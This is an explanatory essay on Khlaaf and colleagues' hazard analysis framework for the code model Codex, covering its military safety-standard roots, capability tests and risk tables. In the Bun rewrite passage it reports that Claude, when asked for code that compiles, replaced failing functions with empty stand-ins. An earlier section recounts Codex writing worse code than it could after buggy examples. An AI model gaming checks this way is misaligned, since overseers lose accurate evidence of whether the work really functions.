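# Khlaaf and Colleagues' Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Language Models

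## What the paper set out to do and the safety methods it borrowed

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), by Heidy Khlaaf, Pamela Mishkin, Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage, describes how OpenAI assessed the risks of Codex, a language model that writes computer code. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A code synthesis model is trained specifically on code so that it can turn a written request into a program. Khlaaf and her colleagues adapted hazard analysis, a procedure that engineers use on safety-critical systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, to such models. They tested what Codex could do before rating any danger, because the way these models fail was still poorly understood.

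### Codex and the people who analysed it

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They made it by further training GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 159 gigabytes of Python from public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. They tested it on 164 hand-written programming problems, each with small programs that check whether an answer works. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, solved none. With a hundred attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. Chen and colleagues compared the problems to easy job-interview questions and expected a strong student fresh from an introductory course to solve more of them than Codex did.

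The model was soon in wide use. A production version powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside a programmer's editor. In August 2021 OpenAI (2021) opened Codex to outside developers through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model, and by May 2022 OpenAI (2022) counted 70 applications that ran on it. GitHub (2022) put Copilot on general sale that June for $10 a month, and Khlaaf and colleagues published their paper about a month later, on July 25. At least some of OpenAI's risk analysis came before the product shipped, because Khlaaf had already finished her work there and left for Zipline, a drone-delivery company, when Chen and colleagues listed their contributors in July 2021. OpenAI retired the original Codex models in March 2023 and reused the name in 2025 for coding agents, which are different products.

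Khlaaf and Mishkin were the primary authors. Khlaaf's background, unusual in machine learning, was in verifying and auditing safety-critical systems, and the 2022 paper takes its method from that field. Her doctorate was in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified. According to the biography for her talk *Standards We Love (for assuring and verifying safety-critical systems)*, she then worked at the consultancy Adelard, where she evaluated safety-critical systems and helped write standards for them. The AI Now Institute, where she is now chief AI scientist, credits her in its profile *Heidy Khlaaf* with leading safety audits on systems from drones to large nuclear plants. Those audits applied standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and DO-178C, for aircraft software.

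Her four co-authors all gave OpenAI as their affiliation. Two of them remain prominent in debates over how AI companies should handle risk. Achiam went on to lead the company's mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had left by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Brundage left in 2024 and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that presses for outside audits of AI developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

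### The vocabulary of system safety

The basic terms are easier to understand with a machine, such as a domestic water heater, than with a language model. The heater has a closed steel tank, a heating element and a thermostat. If the thermostat sticks, the element keeps heating and the pressure rises.

The **hazard** is the condition that can lead to harm, whether or not it ever does. Here it is a closed tank that can overheat. If the tank bursts, engineers call that event a **mishap**. **Severity** is how bad the mishap would be (a bursting tank can kill), and **likelihood** is how probable it is. **Risk** combines severity and likelihood, so a moderately bad failure that happens every month may rank above both a deadly but very rare one and a trivial but constant one. A **hazard control** is anything that removes the hazard or lowers its risk. A relief valve makes a burst less likely, moving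 the heater out of the living space makes a burst less harmful, and using a heater with no tank removes the hazard.

These definitions follow the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E. The first edition dates from July 1969, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information*. System safety is the discipline of managing such risks across a system's whole life, from design to disposal. The goal is to reduce risk to an acceptable level, rather than eliminate it, within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost.

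The standard gives military programmes and their contractors a common way to manage hazards. They document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risk of each, look for controls, apply them, check that they work, and get a designated authority to accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. They then monitor the system for as long as it is in service. The Department also ranks controls by effectiveness, from designing the hazard out at the top to signs, procedures and training at the bottom. A warning sticker on the water heater gives some protection, but the Department advises against relying on it alone for a hazard that could kill.

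The Department's definition of a mishap fits Codex badly. It covers only *unintentional* harm, and counts deaths, injuries, illness, damage to equipment or property, and damage to the environment. Khlaaf and colleagues also wanted to cover people who deliberately use a code-writing model to do harm, and non-physical harms such as discrimination, so they kept the procedure and rewrote the definitions of harm. They also considered how harm is distributed, since a hazard may mostly affect one demographic group.

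### Three kinds of hazard analysis

The standard describes several analyses that a contract can require, and three of them bear on the Codex work.

A *preliminary hazard analysis* needs only a proposed design. The analysts list the hazards they can foresee, give each an initial risk rating and suggest controls, using the best data available, including accident records from similar or older systems. An engineer could do this for the water heater from a sketch, because other heaters have burst.

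In a *subsystem hazard analysis*, engineers check that each component meets its safety requirements and look for failures that the earlier list missed. For example, they would ask at what pressure the relief valve opens and what happens if limescale blocks it.

A *system hazard analysis* covers the assembled whole, especially the interfaces between its parts. For example, a relief valve can pass all its own tests and still spray hot water onto the thermostat's wiring. For both the subsystem and the system analysis, the Department tells analysts to treat the human operator as a component with inputs and outputs. That instruction also suits a programmer who accepts or rejects a model's suggestions.

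Khlaaf and colleagues call their approach "reminiscent of a preliminary System Hazard Analysis", with a further sorting and ranking of hazards within each "subsystem". The 2012 standard has no task of that name. Their description combines the three analyses loosely, since most of the "subsystems" are sources of hazard, such as the uses people make of the model or the laws that apply to it, rather than parts of Codex. The closest match is probably the preliminary analysis, because the other two begin by checking a design against its safety requirements, and Codex seems to have had few. Khlaaf and colleagues list a lack of requirements among the hazards they found. They wanted the breadth of the system-level analysis so that they would not look only at the model's code and miss its effects on areas such as employment.

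The preliminary analysis also relies on past accidents, and Codex was so new that it had hardly any. The Codex analysis starts with a capability evaluation to fill that gap.

### The forerunner of 2021

OpenAI had already published a first hazard analysis of Codex, in Section 7 of the paper by Chen and colleagues. They warned of over-reliance, because Codex can suggest code that looks right but does not do what the user asked, and said that novices may be especially exposed. They found that prompts could lead Codex to produce racist comments, and that the structure of its code could reflect stereotypes about gender or race. They also found that Codex could write vulnerable code, but judged that it did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". They expected the effect on labour to be limited at first, since engineers spend much of their day on things other than writing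 code. They also discussed energy use and copyright.

The part on misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the user wants, rested on an experiment. Chen and colleagues took 30 programming problems and wrote a subtly buggy solution to each. They then gave Codex new problems preceded by three worked examples, either all correct or all buggy. After buggy examples, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap was wider in larger models. They interpreted this as Codex continuing a text in the same style, whether good or bad. They also considered whether the unusual prompts were making the output worse, but thought this unlikely to matter much because GitHub is full of buggy code and the training data included plenty of it.

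Chen and colleagues wrote that they had considered the severity, probability and distribution of harms, but Section 7 has no scale or grades, so a reader cannot tell whether they thought over-reliance was a worse problem than biased code, or by how much.

In Appendix D of the same paper, they sketched a set of attributes for judging how demanding a request a code-writing model can carry out, and promised more detail and results in a "forthcoming paper". That is the 2022 paper, which reuses whole passages of the appendix. They had promised only the evaluation, but the 2022 paper also includes a severity scale, risk ratings and a table of controls.

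### The order of the analysis

Khlaaf and colleagues' procedure comes down to six steps:

1. Evaluate the model's capabilities, using specifications (statements of what a program must do) of increasing difficulty.
2. Identify hazards source by source, noting what could trigger each one and what would follow.
3. Rate each hazard's severity and likelihood, with the capability results as a guide to likelihood. The pair of ratings forms a hazard risk index, such as 2B.
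4. Choose controls.
5. Rate the hazard again, on the assumption that the controls are in place.
6. Verify that the controls work, and go on evaluating the model for as long as it is in use.

From the second step onward this is recognisably the Department's process. The first step is the new one.

Khlaaf and colleagues' 2022 paper uses the buggy-prompt problem from 2021 as a worked case. A programmer using Copilot enters code that contains a bug, and Copilot completes it with further defects. The resulting codebase compromises the security and privacy of the software's users. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, meaning critical severity and probable occurrence. As controls, they named tools that scan code for flaws, training to block malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. With these in place, they lowered the rating to 2C, which is one step less likely but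 equally severe. For verification, they proposed human evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

That second rating is a forecast. Khlaaf and colleagues write that how far each control lowers the risk index "is still an open question", which only evaluation over time can answer.

### Scope and admitted limits

The analysis covers *generative* use, in which Codex writes something for a user, and excludes other uses such as classification. Its reference case is an API that serves the model's output to users. It applies to models trained specifically to write code, not to general chatbots that can also program, though the authors concede that the line between the two is blurry. They offer their severity categories and definitions of harm more broadly, as a foundation for safety work on all language models.

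Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert must put significant effort into reading and classifying the model's outputs. The paper applies this limitation only to the capability evaluation, but Khlaaf extended it to the risk assessment five months later in her summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022). They also want the risk assessment done by a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law. A company that releases new models every few months would have to pay for this work repeatedly, since evaluators learn little about a more capable successor from testing an earlier model.

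The other limit, which matters more to anyone outside OpenAI, is that Khlaaf and colleagues print only a sample of the hazards they identified, citing lack of space. Three appear in the full table, with ratings, controls and means of verification. The other published hazards are listed without ratings. Another developer can copy the method, but cannot check how complete OpenAI's own analysis was or how many hazards it rated as unacceptable.

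## Why the analysis begins with what the model can do

Engineers can rate a new water heater from a sketch because they know how other heaters have failed. OpenAI had no such record for Codex, and Khlaaf and colleagues build their case for testing the model first on that gap:

1. A risk assessment presupposes knowledge of what a system can do, where its limits lie and how it fails. Without that knowledge, analysts cannot tell which harms are possible, let alone how likely they are.
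2. Nobody yet fully understood these things for language models, including those that write code.
3. Developers should therefore evaluate a model's capabilities before they assess its risks, and use the results to estimate how likely each hazard is.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but turning a capability into a likelihood is difficult because the same test result can make one hazard less likely and another more likely. Khlaaf and colleagues rated the danger of people building weapons or aerospace systems with Codex as improbable because the model could handle only narrow tasks. But a model's limitations can also make accidents more likely, since a model that writes faulty code will put faults into the software of anyone who trusts it. More capable models do not simply remove that problem. Chen and colleagues warned in 2021 that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's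 output without checking it, may become harder to guard against as models improve. Khlaaf and colleagues give no rule for converting test results into likelihoods, so the analyst has to decide for each hazard whether a result raises or lowers the likelihood.

### Grading the request instead of the code

Researchers already had ways to measure code, such as *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the independent paths through a program. A program with no branches has one path, and each yes-or-no branch adds another. More branches give a programmer more chances to make mistakes, so the number correlates with bugs. Khlaaf and colleagues rejected cyclomatic complexity as a measure of ability because it varies with the task and with the programmer's experience.

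*Algorithmic complexity* describes how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. When a list doubles in length, a naive sorting routine takes about four times as long, and a good one only slightly more than twice as long. Both routines are in textbooks, so which one the model writes is weak evidence of how hard a problem it can solve.

Both measures also describe finished code, which is right or wrong only relative to what someone asked for. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore graded the specification, to learn how demanding a request Codex could carry out compared with a human programmer.

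Khlaaf and colleagues took their criteria from formal specification, in which engineers state a program's required behaviour in mathematical logic. Such statements are precise, but few everyday programmers can write them, and the languages Codex mainly wrote, such as Python and JavaScript, are poorly suited to formal proof. So the team kept the properties that formal specifications describe and looked for them in plain-English prompts.

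They also separated requests by level. A *high-level* specification states what the system is for and leaves the design open, such as "Let patients book appointments online, and never give two patients the same slot." A *low-level* specification includes the design, such as "Write a function that takes two appointments, each with a start and an end time, and returns true if they overlap." To meet the high-level request, a model must work out that it needs a calendar, a database and an overlap check, decide how they fit together, and resolve any ambiguities in the request.

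### The attributes, and how Codex did on each

Even a low-level request can be hard if it demands difficult reasoning. Khlaaf and colleagues list several kinds.

*Variable interdependencies* are relationships between values that a program must track together. In 2021 Chen and colleagues published an example of Codex failing to track them. They asked for a function that takes four numbers, x, y, z and w, adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. Codex's function adjusted y and x but left w alone, and it returned only z times w. If x is 5, y is 1, z is 2 and w is 6, the right answer is 16, but Codex's function returns 12. In 2022 Khlaaf and colleagues reported encouraging results with two or three variables but trouble with four or more, even when the request was short and fairly low-level.

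*Temporal reasoning* concerns what happens as a program runs. A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property requires that the program makes progress towards some goal. For example, suppose a program reads customer ratings until the user types "done" and then prints the average. It must never divide by zero, even if the user enters no ratings (safety), and once the user types "done" it must stop reading and print something (liveness). A program that does nothing would satisfy the safety property, which is why specifications usually need both. Codex handled such conditions fairly well in short, narrow requests, but when the requests were more complex and unusual, it produced wrong code or none.

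*Concurrency* means that several processes run at once and their steps interleave. Suppose an account holds $100 and two cash machines withdraw $30 and $50 at the same moment. Both read a balance of $100. One writes back $70, then the other writes back $50, which is $30 too much. This is a *race condition*, an error that depends on timing. The usual fix is to make the read and the write *atomic*, or indivisible, with a lock that only one process can hold at a time. Locks can cause a *deadlock*, in which two processes each wait for a lock that the other holds.

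A process may also wait forever for its turn to run, and *fairness* properties (unrelated to discrimination here) rule that out. Weak fairness guarantees turns to a process that stays ready to run. Strong fairness extends the guarantee to a process that repeatedly becomes ready but doesn't stay ready, such as one waiting for a lock that others keep taking. Codex did worst on concurrency, where none of its solutions correctly handled fairness, atomicity or synchronization (the coordination of processes) at any level of specification.

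*Nondeterminism* means that the same input can give different outputs, as in a program that rolls dice. Codex handled random number generation well. It also produced useful routine code for machine learning, such as the lines that load MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On less common requests it made mistakes that Khlaaf and colleagues thought a user could easily correct.

*Hyperproperties* are properties that show up only when someone compares several runs of a program. Imagine a payroll system in which managers enter salaries and clerks can look up the number of employees. *Noninterference* requires the clerk's screen to stay the same whatever salaries the managers enter. If the screen also shows the average salary, the system breaks this rule, but a tester would have to change a salary and run the program again to see the problem. Some programs must leak a little information.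 A login page, for example, has to reveal whether a guessed password was right, so the specification limits how much an attacker can learn from each guess. Khlaaf and colleagues did not really test Codex on hyperproperties. Given the model's other failures, they found it hard even to devise a suitable prompt, and they concluded that it lacked the building blocks for advanced cryptographic code.

Codex also struggled to design a program that spans several modules, the separate units that make up large software. It did best when the whole request fitted in one function or module. Khlaaf and colleagues considered system-level requirements, such as those for an aircraft, beyond its abilities.

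All these findings are expert judgements. Khlaaf and colleagues publish no scores, prompts or number of attempts, so nobody can repeat the evaluation on a newer model to compare the results. Such judgements can also differ. In the main text of their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that Codex struggled with high-level specifications, but in the appendix they credited it with "preliminary capabilities to consistently solve for high-level specifications". The 2022 paper is closer to the view in the main text.

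A deeper problem is that Codex's results varied with how familiar a task was at least as much as with how difficult it was. It could often solve the common form of an exercise but not an unusual one. Within a single module, Khlaaf and colleagues found that success depended largely on the available training data rather than on how abstract the request was. A single word in the prompt often determined whether the code was correct. The attributes rank requests by how hard human programmers find them, and the order was somewhat different for Codex. Failure on a handful of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something, and an analyst who relies on it may wrongly rate a hazard as improbable.

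### The building-block experiment

The 2021 paper contains one numerical test of how Codex performed as tasks became more demanding. Chen and colleagues wrote 13 building blocks, each pairing a one-line description of a simple text operation with one line of code. Examples are "convert the string to lowercase", "remove every third character from the string" and "reverse the order of words in the string". They chained the descriptions into a single request and the code into a matching solution, so they could make tasks of any length without making any single step harder.

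Each additional block cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. At five blocks, the pass rate would be roughly 1/16 to 1/81 of the one-block rate. Chen and colleagues pointed out that human programmers differ, since someone who can chain two such steps should be able to chain any number.

The experiment tests much less than the 2022 attributes cover, because every request is low-level and spells out each step. But other researchers can repeat it, and it fits the finding that Codex could not keep track of more than three variables.

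### How far the baseline has moved

Later models also do worse as requests include more demands, but their success rate falls more slowly. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) measured how often models satisfy every constraint in a request. Each added constraint multiplied the success rate by between 0.72 and 0.98, depending on the model. For Codex, each added building block multiplied it by between 0.33 and 0.5. The comparison is loose because the 2026 test did not involve writing code. Still, the best of these models would keep about 89% of its initial success rate after five extra constraints, while Codex kept 3% at most after five extra blocks.

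*CodeWalk* (2026) is closer to the original design. It chains verified programming problems into longer tasks. Frontier models still got substantially worse as the chains grew, and their failures on the individual problems did not fully explain the drop, because combining the problems caused additional errors.

The result also depends on which tools the model can use. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems unlike their training data (out-of-distribution, or "OOD"). Without tools, the models failed badly as the problems gained more layers, but this collapse did not occur when they could write and run code. Evaluating a model without tools can therefore underestimate what a product built on it can do, and a likelihood rating based on that evaluation would be too low for some kinds of misuse.

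The change is clearest in concurrency, where Codex had no correct solutions. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 115 Java concurrency problems based on a standard textbook. It checked the answers with Java PathFinder, which explores the possible orderings of a program's parallel steps, within set limits. This is much stricter than running the program a few times, since a race condition may appear in only one ordering out of thousands.

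| Model | Solved at first attempt | Solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 73.9% |

Stronger models have since superseded these, but GPT-5's first attempts still included six race conditions and two deadlocks. Huang and colleagues also inspected by hand 115 programs that had passed the automatic check, and found that nine were wrong. In one, each parallel process worked on its own copy of data that the processes should have shared. The programming problems were also small, so the good scores may not carry over to large systems.

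The rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript software, provides evidence on work across many modules. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines, in 1,448 files, from the programming language Zig to Rust with up to 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude working at once. After eleven days, the new version passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He later counted 19 regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did, and reports that his team has fixed them all.

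Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, but outsiders can check part of the account. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files.

The project clearly overturns the 2022 finding about work across several modules. It is weaker evidence on high-level specifications, because Claude had an unusually detailed one. The old code defined what every part should do, and a test suite with more than a million checks showed where the new code went wrong. Sumner also supervised closely. At one point he asked for code that would compile, and Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He had to change the reviewing instances' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds.

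Khlaaf and colleagues expected their baseline to become outdated, and wrote that the weapons and aerospace risk might grow as the model advanced. Any rating that assumes the model cannot do something therefore needs review whenever a new model, or a new set of tools around an old one, changes what is possible.

### The objection from safety engineering

In April 2025, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, published *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper about military uses of AI. They grant that bringing systematic safety thinking to capability evaluations "can provide constructive outcomes", and cite the 2022 paper as an example, but they deny that such evaluations identify hazards in the safety engineer's sense. A hazard in that sense belongs to a particular system in a particular setting. For example, a capability test gives the same result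 for Codex's failure at concurrency whether the code is for a student's homework, where the failure is a nuisance, or for an insulin pump, where it could be lethal.

Khlaaf and West compare AI evaluation with the certification of aircraft. Regulators approve a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements, and have no generic test for all vehicles. Likewise, they argue, a model's score on puzzles or general tasks cannot show that it is fit to select military targets. They also reject assessing a model's "general" safety, because the range of possible uses would make the risks impossible to evaluate. They worry most that AI companies and defence agencies are replacing established safety assessments with broad capability tests.

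The 2025 paper is also in some tension with the earlier aim of measuring Codex against human ability. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk in defence, arguing that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, since the 2022 paper used the comparison to describe what Codex could do, not to decide how much risk to accept. But the building-block experiment supports the later caution, because anyone judging Codex by human standards would have expected a model that could chain two steps to manage five.

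The 2022 paper contains a partial reply to the main objection. Khlaaf and colleagues call the capability evaluation "a starting point", follow it with a search for hazards in particular applications, and ask for testing "in specific contexts of use and in the real world". So the objection applies most strongly to developers who stop after the capability tests. It still partly applies to the original work, because Khlaaf and colleagues recommend testing in context but don't report any.

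The best argument for starting with capabilities is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use to analyse, and its developer must decide whether to release it before knowing what customers will build. Khlaaf and West would answer that the developer should then make no claim of safety until someone specifies a use. Khlaaf had already proposed a way to specify one in 2023, by defining the conditions in which a system is meant to work, known as its operational design domain. The disagreement is partly about who needs the evidence to make a decision. A company can use capability tests to learn which kinds of misuse a model is capable of before deciding whether to release it, but a manufacturer deciding whether to put code written by the model into an insulin pump needs evidence about the pump.

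## How severity and likelihood are rated

Khlaaf and colleagues use a table to turn each hazard's severity and likelihood grades into a decision, which can be as drastic as halting operations. Most of this method comes from the military. The descriptions of harm are partly new, and they cause some of the method's problems.

### Severity and the four losses

The severity categories follow *MIL-STD-882E* closely. Both sets appear here in slightly shortened form.

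| Category | Khlaaf and colleagues | *MIL-STD-882E* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability, direct harm, system loss, or irreversible significant environmental impact | **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental impact, or a loss of $10 million or more |
| 2 | **Critical:** permanent partial disability; injuries, incitement, manipulation, radicalization or discriminatory harm that may put multiple people in hospital; consequential error affecting many people; or reversible significant environmental impact | **Critical:** permanent partial disability; injuries or occupational illness that may put at least three people in hospital; reversible significant environmental impact; or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
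| 3 | **Major:** injury or consequential error affecting a few people, or reversible moderate environmental impact | **Marginal:** injury or illness costing at least one work day, reversible moderate environmental impact, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | **Minor:** injury or consequential error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental impact | **Negligible:** injury or illness costing no work days, minimal environmental impact, or a loss under $100,000 |

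Khlaaf and colleagues dropped the thresholds for dollar losses and lost work days, along with the threshold of three people in hospital. Those numbers were crude, but two analysts could agree on a grade more easily with them than with "a few" and "many".

The unfamiliar terms in the new categories refer to four losses, which the paper defines separately. All four losses concern information the API creates or provides.

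| Loss | Definition, shortened | One of the paper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Causes or contributes to a risk of physical, emotional or psychological injury, or of damage to property or the environment; denies people important services; infringes human rights; or erodes social and democratic structures | Abusive content that makes someone suffer |
| Incitement, manipulation or radicalization | Is a significant cause of someone harming themselves, others, property or the environment, or drives people towards extremism | A recommendation engine that steers users to hateful content |
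| Discriminatory harm | Contributes to systemic harm against a group | Hidden discrimination against loan or job applicants |
| Consequential error | Leads people or institutions into errors of judgement that damage quality of life | A tool that claims to detect criminality from a person's face |

The last loss covers misinformation only where it does damage. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating doesn't count.

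The severity table's weak point is direct harm, which it puts in the catastrophic category without any threshold. On a literal reading, one abusive comment that upsets one user is rated as severe as a death. The same comment could also be rated minor, since category 4 includes injuries with no long-term effect. An analyst would presumably use common sense here, but the rating would then depend on the analyst's judgement rather than the definition.

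The critical category has the opposite fault. In the military text, the hospitalization condition applies to injuries and illness. Khlaaf and colleagues added incitement, manipulation, radicalization and discrimination to the same sentence, so the condition now seems to apply to them too. Software that quietly rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group would not meet that condition, because it hospitalizes no one. It can still reach category 2 as a consequential error affecting many people, but the mention of discriminatory harm is then nearly useless.

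Khlaaf (2023) fixed this part in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Her revised critical category covers incitement, manipulation, radicalization or discrimination "that may result in mental or physical harm", and does not mention hospitalization. She also restored financial damage as "asset loss", but without dollar figures. Direct harm stayed in the catastrophic category, so the problem of the abusive comment remains.

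### Likelihood

Khlaaf and colleagues name five levels of likelihood and report using a numerical guide based on *MIL-STD-882E*, but they don't print it. The descriptions and numbers below come from the military standard, where the numbers are an optional example in an appendix.

| Level | Expected over the life of one item | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, frequent | Often | 10% or more |
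| B, probable | Several times | 1% to 10% |
| C, occasional | At some time | 0.1% to 1% |
| D, remote | Unlikely but possible | One in a million to 0.1% |
| E, improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Below one in a million |

Likelihood levels B and C each span a factor of ten, while level D spans a factor of a thousand. The military scale also has a level F, which the Codex scale omits, for hazards that engineers have eliminated altogether. Warnings and training can never bring a hazard to that level.

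### From two grades to a decision

Each of the twenty possible values of the hazard risk index leads to one of four decisions.

| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A Frequent** | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with review |
| **B Probable** | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| **C Occasional** | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
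| **D Remote** | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |
| **E Improbable** | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |

If a risk is "unacceptable", the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. If it is "undesirable", upper management decides whether to accept it. Risks in the next lower band need a management review, and those in the lowest band need no review.

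Khlaaf and colleagues cite only the 2012 standard, but these bands come from an older edition. *MIL-STD-882C* (1993) has the same four groups of codes in one of two sample tables in an appendix. It also uses the term "hazard risk index", which the 2012 edition replaces with "risk assessment code", and lists "system loss" as catastrophic, which the 2012 edition does not. The 2012 table sorts risks into high, serious, medium and low. Matching these to the four bands above gives the same rating in seventeen of the twenty cells, and the Codex table is one band stricter in the other three (3A, 2D and 3C).

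A larger difference is who decides. Under *MIL-STD-882C*, the "managing activity", normally the government body buying the system, decides whether to accept an undesirable risk, and the contractor has to persuade it. *MIL-STD-882E* also requires a user representative to agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. In the Codex version, the developer's own executives decide, and the table includes no role for users.

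The index is looked up from ordered grades by pairing a severity number with a likelihood letter. Khlaaf and colleagues make this slightly unclear by writing that such an index is typically "based on the product" of probability and severity and calling theirs a "cross product", although they don't multiply the grades. *MIL-STD-882C* explains that multiplying is a bad idea because different pairs can give the same result, which hides information that matters for setting priorities. Suppose an analyst scores severity from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic) and likelihood from 1 (improbable) to 5 (frequent). A critical but improbable hazard and a minor, occasional one would both score 3, but the decision table requires a review for the first (2E) and not for the second (4C).

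Khlaaf and colleagues do not grade who suffers the harm. They considered it separately, but give no rule for how it should change a rating. The precedent in *MIL-STD-882C* is to distinguish between hazards with the same index by their social, economic and political effects. The standard gives the example of a small radioactive leak that causes no physical damage but extreme political damage.

### The three published ratings

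| Hazard | First rating | Proposed controls | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| State actors or others use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E: acceptable with review | Rate limits; limits on generating nested or helper functions | 3E: acceptable with review |
| Codex writes code that encodes bias, such as an application that assumes only two genders | 2B: unacceptable | Usage policies, blocked completions, documentation, curated training data | 2C: undesirable |
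| Codex answers buggy code with more bugs | 2B: unacceptable | Code-scanning tools, training against malicious suggestions, documentation | 2C: undesirable |

In their table, Khlaaf and colleagues rate biased and buggy completions as each serious enough to stop operations until someone deals with them. Even with every listed control in place, both still need a decision from upper management. Copilot was already on general sale when the paper came out, so someone had presumably accepted these risks or rated them differently for that product. Khlaaf and colleagues don't report who decided or which controls were in use.

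The weapons row is stranger because the paper credits the controls with lowering the severity by two grades, from catastrophic to major, rather than the likelihood. Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send, which should make it harder to build a weapon with Codex and so lower the likelihood. But the row describes deaths of civilians and soldiers, and a slower route to the same weapon wouldn't reduce those deaths to injuries to a few people, though one could argue that limits on helper functions keep users to smaller and less dangerous systems. Part of the explanation may be that the hazard was already rated E, the lowest likelihood on the scale, so only the severity grade could still fall.

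Crediting the controls with a two-grade reduction in severity made no practical difference in 2022, because 1E and 3E lead to the same decision. It would matter if the likelihood rose, and the "improbable" grade rested on Codex's narrow abilities, which current models have surpassed. If the severity stays catastrophic and the likelihood rises one level, the rating becomes 1D, which needs an upper-management decision. A rise of two levels gives 1C, which means stopping operations. If the analyst still credits the controls with the severity reduction, those ratings become 3D and 3C, each one band lower. That questionable reduction would then determine whether a product stays on the market.

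A weapons programme also needs materials, testing and expertise that code can't supply. The likelihood depends on how many people have these and lack only the software, so better coding ability alone doesn't determine which likelihood level is right today.

### Testing likelihood against data

Measurements do exist for insecure code. The 2021 finding that buggy prompts yield worse code supports the claim that the hazard is real, but it doesn't show how often working programmers submit such prompts or how often the resulting code harms anyone.

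Khlaaf and colleagues also cite *An Empirical Cybersecurity Evaluation of GitHub Copilot's Code Contributions* (2021), by Hammond Pearce, Baleegh Ahmad and colleagues. Pearce and his colleagues wrote 89 programming scenarios in which a careless answer would create a well-known security weakness. Copilot produced 1,689 programs in response, and about 40% were vulnerable. The researchers chose risky scenarios on purpose, so the figure doesn't apply to Copilot's code in general.

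Models released after Codex also write insecure code. In *BaxBench* (2025), Mark Vero, Niels Mündler and colleagues asked newer models to write 392 web back ends (the part of an application that runs on a server), then attacked the results. On average, they could exploit around half of the programs that worked correctly. The tasks were different from those given to Codex and much larger, so the two studies can't show whether models' code became more or less secure.

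Such figures are hard to place on the scale because 40% is the share of programs with a flaw. For users to be harmed, a programmer must also accept the code and ship it, and an attacker must find the weakness and use it. The probability of all that is lower, perhaps much lower, and none of these studies measures it. If 40% were used as the likelihood anyway, it would be far above the 10% line for "frequent", and the buggy-code hazard might be rated 2A instead of 2B. Controls that lower the likelihood by one level would then bring it only to 2B, which is still unacceptable.

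A likelihood grade means little until the analyst states the unit of exposure it refers to. *MIL-STD-882E* defines frequency as mishaps divided by exposure, and suggests denominators such as flight hours, missile firings or years of service. It also requires military programmes to document their numerical definitions. Khlaaf and colleagues don't state whether their likelihood levels refer to one completion, one user or a year of the whole service.

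The rating can depend on whether likelihood is measured per completion or across the whole service. As an invented example, suppose a critical failure occurs in just under one completion in a million, and the service delivers a million completions a day. Per completion, the failure is improbable, so its rating is 2E, acceptable with review. Across the service, it is expected about once a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. That makes the rating 2A and changes the decision from a review to a shutdown, although the model is the same.

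The military standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, warns that the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and can't come from historical data. It therefore uses a second table for software, which replaces likelihood with the software's degree of control over hardware. The more control the software has, and the worse the possible accident, the more analysis and testing the developer must do. Khlaaf and colleagues adapted the ordinary table instead. They had some reason to, because Codex only suggested code and its developer couldn't know which machines that code would end up controlling. The warning about probability still applies, and Khlaaf came close to conceding it in a 2023 paper. She kept the grid of twenty codes but printed no decisions beside it, and she put the determination of likelihood outside the paper's scope.

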